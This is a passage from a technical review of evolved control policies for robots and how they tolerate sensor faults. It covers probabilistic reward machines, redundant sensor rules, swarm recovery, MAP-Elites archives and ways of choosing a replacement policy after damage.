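| Dim, learning | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Learning restored the behaviour in dim light, though the robot's path was less steady. In the original bright light, learning made the robot turn left immediately and get stuck against a wall. Hammami and colleagues attribute this to a learning rate that was too high for those conditions. The formula probably made the problem worse, because the rate rises with F, so a robot changes its weights fastest when it is already performing well. The rate at F = 0.9 is 4.5 times the rate at F = 0.1.

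In a second test, the researchers narrowed the maze with obstacles. The robot crashed without learning. Learning let it avoid the obstacles, but only after the researchers had reduced the base rate from 0.002 to 0.000015. So someone had to choose the rate for each kind of change, and the method could not detect when nothing had changed. The fitness formula also includes the distance to the goal, which a simulator can always supply but a robot with faulty sensors may not be able to measure.

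### Keeping several possibilities open

One false reading can move a program to the wrong stage of its task, as with the parking program that reverses too early. A program can avoid such jumps by storing a probability for each stage. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reward machines, which are small diagrams of the stages of a task, with rules for moving between them and a reward for finishing. The method learns the diagram by logical inference from past runs and trains a neural network to choose the actions, so neither is evolved.

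In one example, an agent on a grid of 108 cells must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Two cells contain coffee machines. The agent's coffee detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. If it signals coffee, the probability that there really is a machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The method records a 65% chance that the agent has its coffee and a 35% chance that it doesn't. The first figure is far below 99% because cells without a machine are much more common than cells with one, so their rare false alarms add up. The neural network receives both numbers and can learn to try another machine before it heads for the office.

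Parac and colleagues tested the method with detections that were right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time. At all three levels, it solved the coffee task and a version with an added errand to collect mail. On a harder task with four places to visit in order, it succeeded at 100% and 90% but did worse at 80%. An earlier method that treated every detection as certain worked well when detections were perfect but got worse when some were wrong. A neural network with a learned memory did not reliably solve any of these tasks, even with perfect detections.

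A simpler approach is to accept a detection only if its probability exceeds a threshold. With detections that were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, and the agent learned nothing.

Repeated signals can also make the probabilities misleading. If the agent bumps into a wall and stays in a cell where the detector signals coffee three times in a row, the method treats each signal as new evidence. The probability that the agent has coffee rises from 65% to 88% (1 − 0.35²) and then 96% (1 − 0.35³), although the repeated signals add no new information. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments, where the agents usually kept moving. A stuck sensor would repeat its signal wherever the agent went, and the method would soon assign a probability of almost 100% to something false.

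### How memory can make a fault worse

Memory can prolong the effects of a fault, as the running sum does in the racing program. In the four-line CartPole program, a single false reading enters the running total in `s1` and then spreads to the other registers. With the published constants, and ignoring the cart's own response, the longest-lasting part of the error shrinks by about 2.6% per step, so it takes about 88 steps to fall to a tenth of its original size.

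A slow fault can corrupt the prediction used to detect it. If the small robot's program corrects its prediction a little with every reading, a sensor that drifts by a millimetre per step shifts the prediction too, and the gap between reading and prediction may never reach 12 centimetres. The program could refuse to store any reading that differs too much from the prediction, but a program that rejects such readings would drive on if a person stepped in front of the robot and the correct reading dropped from 2 metres to 0.4 in one step.

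Memory also makes a program harder to read. The small robot's original rule always does the same thing at 0.4 metres, but with memory the action can also depend on everything the robot has sensed since it started, so a reader has to follow the registers from step to step. Kelly and colleagues managed a full mathematical analysis of the CartPole program because it has only four lines and no conditions. The walking policy is much harder to analyse because it begins each episode with 608 evolved numbers in its registers and can run different functions at each step.

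Memory also makes these policies harder to test. A fault that does no harm at step 100 may be serious at step 500, when the registers hold different values. Testers therefore have to introduce each fault at several different times and continue each test after the sensor recovers.

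## Redundant rules and sets of alternative policies

A policy without memory can still work after a sensor fails if another sensor provides the same information and the program doesn't need both. Suppose the small robot has three distance sensors that all face the same wall. The table compares four ways of combining them. In the last one, each sensor contributes a turning rate of (1 − reading)/3, or zero if the reading is above 1 metre, and the program adds the three contributions.

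| Rule | Wall at 0.4 m, one sensor stuck at 2 m | Open space, one sensor stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Turn if all three read below 0.5 | drives into the wall | drives on correctly |
| Turn if any reads below 0.5 | turns correctly | turns forever |
| Turn if at least two read below 0.5 | turns correctly | drives on correctly |
| Add three turning rates | turns at 0.4 instead of 0.6 | turns at 0.33 instead of 0 |

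A rule that needs all three inputs fails completely when one of them sticks at a high value. A rule that sums the inputs loses only a third of its strength, and a program that could identify the failed sensor could multiply the other two contributions by 1.5 to restore the full turning rate. But the sum also responds in part to every false alarm, which a rule that needs only two of the three inputs ignores.

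Engineers call the additive design disjunctive control, or Combs control after William Combs. It needs fewer rules than a table that covers every combination of readings. If each of three readings can be near, middling or far, the table has 27 rows, while three separate lists have nine entries in total. But some decisions depend on a combination of readings. For example, a plain sum can't exactly reproduce the rule that a robot should reverse only if the front is blocked and the rear is clear.

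### A swarm that loses a sensor

In *Evolutionary Recovery from Sensor Failure in a Trained Multi-objective Swarm*, Roach, Marks and Thompson used Combs control for simulated agents that guard a base and hunt enemy units. For each kind of object an agent can sense, a separate function converts the object's distance into attraction or repulsion, and the agent moves according to the combined result. Agents act as defenders, scouts or recruiters. Each role has its own functions, and thresholds determine when an agent switches roles. Evolution tunes the functions and thresholds but does not change the program's structure.

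Killing an enemy takes at least three agents, and a run ends when ten projectiles have hit the base. Fitness is the time survived, multiplied by the share of agents still alive and by a factor that rewards short travel distances. The researchers evolved the swarm with all its sensors, then removed one sensor and continued evolution from the trained population. They did this separately for each of four sensors.

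| Sensor removed | Score after further evolution | How the swarm changed |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile sensor | slightly lower | defenders circle the base at a radius of 40 instead of 50, and faster, so they run into projectiles they can't detect |
| Base sensor | about the same | defenders form a loose crowd, and the centre sensor pulls them back at about 50 units from the base instead of 250 |
| Group sensor, which counts nearby agents | lower | scouts search in groups, so they no longer need to recruit help |
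| Centre sensor, which measures distance from the base | far lower | most scouts stay at the base as reserves for a ring of eight defenders |

The base and centre sensors carry overlapping information, but only the centre sensor works at any distance, so it can replace the base sensor but has no substitute itself. Without the centre sensor, scouts wander off the map, and evolution produced policies that mostly defended instead of hunting enemies.

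Scores fell in all four cases when the sensor was removed, then improved through further evolution in the simulator, so the experiment is mainly evidence of fault recovery. It doesn't show how much the additive design helped, because Roach and colleagues did not compare it with rules that need several inputs together. Removing a sensor is also a mild fault for an additive design, since the missing term contributes nothing, whereas a stuck sensor would have kept pulling the agents towards an object that wasn't there.

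### How MAP-Elites builds a set of policies

Continued evolution takes time that a damaged robot may not have. An alternative is to evolve many different policies in advance and switch to another one after a fault. Quality-diversity search produces such a set, and its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

1. The designer chooses descriptors, which are numbers that describe a policy without saying how good it is. For the small robot, these could be the share of time it spends turning and its average distance from the nearest wall. Ten ranges for each descriptor make a grid of 100 cells.
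2. The search creates random policies, runs each one, and records its fitness and descriptors.
3. Each policy goes into the cell that matches its descriptors. If the cell is occupied, the search keeps the policy with the higher fitness.
4. The search picks a stored policy at random, mutates it, runs the result and places it in the same way.
5. Step 4 repeats until the computing budget runs out. The filled grid is called an archive.

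In MAP-Elites, a policy competes only with others in its cell, so a poor but unusual policy can survive and lead to something better. In the earlier local-optimum example, one path from `front < 0.5` to `spare < 50` goes through `front < 50`, which makes the robot turn constantly. Ordinary evolution discards that rule, but MAP-Elites can store it in a cell for robots that always turn. A later mutation can then replace `front` with `spare`, which reads in centimetres, to produce the good rule, `spare < 50`.

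When a new rule makes the robot behave just as the original did, both belong in the same cell and the archive keeps only one. A set of policies with diverse behaviour may therefore lack a backup for some sensors.

### Cartesian programs for mazes and walking robots

In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies*, Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson used MAP-Elites to evolve Cartesian programs of up to 50 nodes. Nadizar's *Towards Bio-Inspired Interpretable Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the experiments in detail. Two of the four tasks were to find the exit of a maze. In one, the policy controlled a moving point and received its position. In the other, it controlled a wheeled robot with three laser distance sensors and two contact sensors. The remaining tasks were to make a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker travel as far as possible without falling.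 The hopper had 11 sensor readings and the walker had 17.

For the mazes, the behaviour descriptors were the agent's final coordinates. For the legged robots, they were the share of time each leg touched the ground. Every task also used two structural descriptors, the numbers of active one-input and two-input functions, each divided by 50.

One version of the search combined all the descriptors in a single archive. The others kept separate archives for behaviour and structure, so a policy could survive by being the best in either. These versions chose parents from the behaviour archive, the structure archive or both. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary evolution on Cartesian programs and MAP-Elites on neural networks, with behaviour descriptors only. Each method had a million evaluations per run and 30 runs per task.

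Every diversity search found better policies than ordinary evolution on all four tasks. But choosing parents only from the structure archive gave worse results than the other diversity searches on every task except the point maze.

The search included no sensor faults. Afterwards, the researchers made one sensor at a time return zero and retested every policy in the final archive or population. The three versions that chose parents by behaviour, or by both behaviour and structure, produced policies that still performed well. Ordinary evolution did poorly, and the neural networks' performance dropped a lot. The thesis plots these scores but doesn't list them by sensor.

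Differences in robustness may explain only part of the gap. Ordinary evolution already scored lower with working sensors. Its final population also contained only 100 policies, many of them probably close relatives, so there were fewer distinct alternatives to choose from in the damage test.

### One surviving policy or a replacement for each fault

The thesis describes the choice of policy in the damage test in two ways, and they answer different questions. Suppose an archive contains three policies with these invented scores:

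| Policy | Sensor 1 dead | Sensor 2 dead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the description of the experimental settings, the researchers choose the policy that does best under each fault. In the example, that is A when sensor 2 works and B when sensor 1 works, for a score of 90 either way. To get this score, the robot must detect the fault and switch policies. In the description of the results, the researchers average each policy's scores over all single faults and choose the policy with the highest average. That would be C, which scores 60 and needs no detector, because the designer can install it before anything breaks.

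Neither procedure tests whether the policy that performs best under normal conditions still works after a fault. A strong result therefore shows that the archive contains a suitable policy, but the policy already running on the robot may still fail.

Nadizar gives two explanations for the good results. Genetic programming tends to produce programs that ignore some sensors, and a diverse archive contains programs that use the sensors in different ways. The best policy for the wheeled robot in one archive illustrates the first point. In plain notation, it is:

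```
left wheel  = 10 * L + log(F > 0.1)
right wheel = 0.1 - C - cos(exp(10 * L))
```

L and F are the left and front laser readings, and C is the right contact sensor, which reads 1 if it touches a wall and −1 otherwise. The comparison equals 1 if it is true, which makes its logarithm zero. The policy doesn't use the right laser or the left contact sensor, so it would drive the same way if either failed.

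A dead left laser would be much worse. If L is stuck at zero while the path ahead is clear beyond 0.1 and nothing touches the right side, the left wheel gets a command of zero and the right wheel gets 0.1 + 1 − cos(1) ≈ 0.56, so the robot circles to the left. It would need a policy that doesn't depend on that laser.

Having two policies from a walker archive available would leave at least one unaffected by most single-sensor failures. The best performer reads sensors 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 12, and the policy that scored highest on a measure of readability reads 3, 8, 10, 12 and 13. If any one of the 17 sensors other than 3 or 12 fails, at least one of the two policies is unaffected. Both read sensors 3 and 12, so a failure of either could disable the replacement as well as the original.

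### Diversity in the body, the controller and the behaviour

Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptability in Embodied Agents*, extended the idea to robots whose bodies also evolve. They evolved robots for simple locomotion, then tested them without further evolution ("zero-shot" transfer) on 18 new tasks, including moving through new environments and interacting with objects. They concluded that adaptability benefits from several kinds of diversity at once, and that graph controllers performed as well as neural networks.

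Nadizar's thesis contains an earlier version with four new tasks: crossing a rope bridge, carrying an object, jumping onto platforms and crawling through a cave. The simulated robots consist of soft square blocks, some of which expand and contract. All the blocks in a robot run the same controller, which receives 27 readings from the block and its neighbours. The search kept three archives:

- The body archive sorted robots by the share of blocks that could move and by how elongated the body was.
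- The controller archive used the same counts of functions as the maze and walking study, or measures of connectivity for neural networks.
- The behaviour archive used the frequency of the robot's vertical movement and the share of time it touched the ground.

After evolving robots on flat ground, the researchers retested every stored robot on each new task and selected the best. The body archive was the most useful, followed by the behaviour archive, while diversity of controllers mattered least. Robots from ordinary evolution usually transferred poorly. Running ordinary evolution directly on a new task gave better results in most cases, but required a separate search for each task.

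These results support storing alternatives as a response to environmental change, because the tests changed the task and left the sensors working. They are less relevant to repairs in the field, because the most useful kind of diversity in the thesis was diversity of bodies, and a robot can quickly load another controller but usually can't swap its body.

One graph controller from the thesis is simple enough to show how a sensor fault would spread. Each block expands if its left neighbour is moving forward faster than its lower-right neighbour, and otherwise contracts. At most two blocks read any given speed sensor, so a dead sensor would directly affect only a small part of the robot. The thesis did not test this.

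### Choosing a replacement after damage

Testing every stored policy on the damaged robot is the simplest way to find a replacement, but it is slow. Suppose a set contains 1,000 policies, and each trial takes 10 seconds, plus 20 seconds to return the robot to the start. Testing the full set takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the scores are noisy and each policy needs five trials, the test takes almost 42 hours.

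Antoine Cully and colleagues reduced the number of trials with a method called Intelligent Trial and Error. Allard, Smith and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery* (2022) that MAP-Elites first produced about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. After damage, the robot tried a few of them and used the results to predict how the others would perform. *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* describes a demonstration in which one leg lost power, and similar tests on a robot arm.

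The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that policies with similar descriptors perform similarly. Let sᵢ be the simulated score of policy i, y its measured score on the damaged robot, and r the assumed similarity between policies i and j, from 0 to 1. If we ignore measurement noise, the prediction for policy j after one trial is

sⱼ + r(y − sᵢ).

Suppose a gait that reached 30 centimetres per second in simulation reaches only 10 on the damaged robot. A similar gait with a simulated speed of 29 and r = 0.9 now has a predicted speed of 29 − 0.9 × 20 = 11. A very different gait with a simulated speed of 25 and r = 0.1 has a predicted speed of 25 − 0.1 × 20 = 23, so it is a better choice for the next trial. The model also tracks how uncertain each prediction is, which allows the robot to try gaits whose predicted speeds are uncertain.

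If ten guided trials are enough, the search takes five minutes instead of more than eight hours. Evolved programs allow an even faster search when the failed sensor is known, because tracing the inputs through the code shows which policies don't use it. The stored scores of those policies still apply. If each of the 1,000 policies reads six of 17 sensors chosen at random, about 650 of them don't use the failed one.

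| Method | Trials on the damaged robot | Time | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every policy | 1,000 | 8 h 20 min | that something is wrong |
| Guided trials, if ten are enough | 10 | 5 min | that something is wrong |
| Test every policy in a simulator | none | depends on the simulator | which fault occurred and what the sensor now returns |
| Trace the code | none | seconds | which sensor failed |

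Tracing is less useful after a leg breaks, since reading the code doesn't reveal how a gait will perform with a different body.

### How well replacement works

Most tests of replacement policies involve damaged legs or joints, and none of those described below used evolved programs like Nadizar's. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) applied guided trials to neural policies for a simulated four-legged robot with damaged joints. Archives from two versions of the search contained policies that allowed the robot to move in every damage scenario. Archives from other versions contained weaker policies and did not allow the same recovery, because guided trials can find a good policy only if the archive has one.

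Allard and colleagues tried to provide more alternatives by building gaits in layers. The bottom layer stores one-second movements for a single leg, the middle layer combines six of these into a step, and the top layer chains three steps. In a simulated maze, compared with the best existing method, this approach took 20% fewer actions in the hardest scenarios and reduced complete failures by 57%. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2023) later reported up to 43% fewer actions on a physical robot.

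The leg movements in the layered method follow fixed rhythms and don't respond to sensor readings. A sensor fault could distort the robot's estimates of its position or of how well a gait works, but it couldn't change the gait itself. The results are therefore evidence about broken legs, not about policies that rely on sensors.

In *QED*, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) evolved an archive of neural controllers for a swarm of ten simulated wheeled robots, with tasks such as patrolling an arena or moving as a flock. They then injected eight kinds of sensor and motor faults at random and searched the archive for a better controller. Switching to it reduced the effect of the faults by a factor of two to three. For example, a fault that would have lowered the swarm's score by 30 points would lower it by only 10 to 15.

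Bossens and Tarapore also tried an archive that described each controller by its test conditions. These conditions combined six properties, including arena size, the number of robots and the range of two kinds of sensor. Each property had four possible values, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Each mutated controller ran under a random combination and competed only with the controller stored for that combination. The archive could therefore contain controllers suited to short-range sensors, and it helped the swarm recover from severe faults.

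### Detection, safety and shared sensors

A stored replacement policy helps only if something triggers the switch to it. A robot with a stuck distance sensor may appear to drive normally until it hits a wall. The faulty sensor may also distort the trial scores, as it could the reward of Mabu and colleagues' wall-following robot.

Trials can themselves cause damage. If each trial has a 5% chance of making a robot fall, ten trials have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one fall. This may be acceptable for a small robot on a soft floor, but not for an aircraft or a machine that works near people. For these, the designer would have to choose the replacements in advance, either in a simulator or by tracing the code.

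Policies that behave differently also offer little protection if they all rely on the same sensor. One robot might follow the left wall slowly and another might cross the middle of the room at speed, yet both might read `front` to avoid collisions. An archive sorted by speed and position would store both policies, but both would fail if `front` failed.

### Sorting policies by the sensors they use

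An archive could avoid this problem by using each policy's inputs as its descriptor. With 17 sensors, a cell for every combination would require 2¹⁷ = 131,072 cells. A smaller archive would need only 18, with one for the best policy overall and one for the best policy that does not use each sensor. Adding a cell for the best policy that avoids each pair of sensors would take 136 more.

For each new policy, the search would trace its inputs and compare its fitness with that of the policy stored in the cell for each sensor it doesn't use. The small robot's archive could then keep `front < 0.5` in the cell for a dead `spare` and `spare < 50` in the cell for a dead `front`, even though the two rules produce the same behaviour. If `front` failed, the robot could switch to `spare < 50` without any trials.

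The search would not have to test each policy against a long list of simulated sensor faults, since a policy that doesn't read a sensor performs the same whatever value that sensor returns. The archive would also show early on when the robot may need a physical spare for a sensor, because even the best policy that ignores that sensor would perform badly after a thorough search. This would probably happen with the swarm's centre sensor.

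This descriptor can miss policies that tolerate a sensor fault. The rule `front < 0.5 or spare < 50` still works when one of its sensors sticks at 2 metres, but it reads both, so it would not qualify for either sensor's cell. Designers who want a single robust policy as well as replacements would still have to run fault tests.

Nobody seems to have tested an archive of this kind against sensor faults. Shahnazari and colleagues sort their rule lists by length and average threshold, so a CartPole rule that reads the pole's angle and angular velocity would share a cell with one that applies the same thresholds to the cart's position and speed. The closest evidence comes from Nadizar's wheeled robot, where policies that relied heavily on the same sensor tended to cluster in the structure archive. A policy's function counts therefore gave some indication of which sensors it needed, although the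 search never recorded the policy's inputs.
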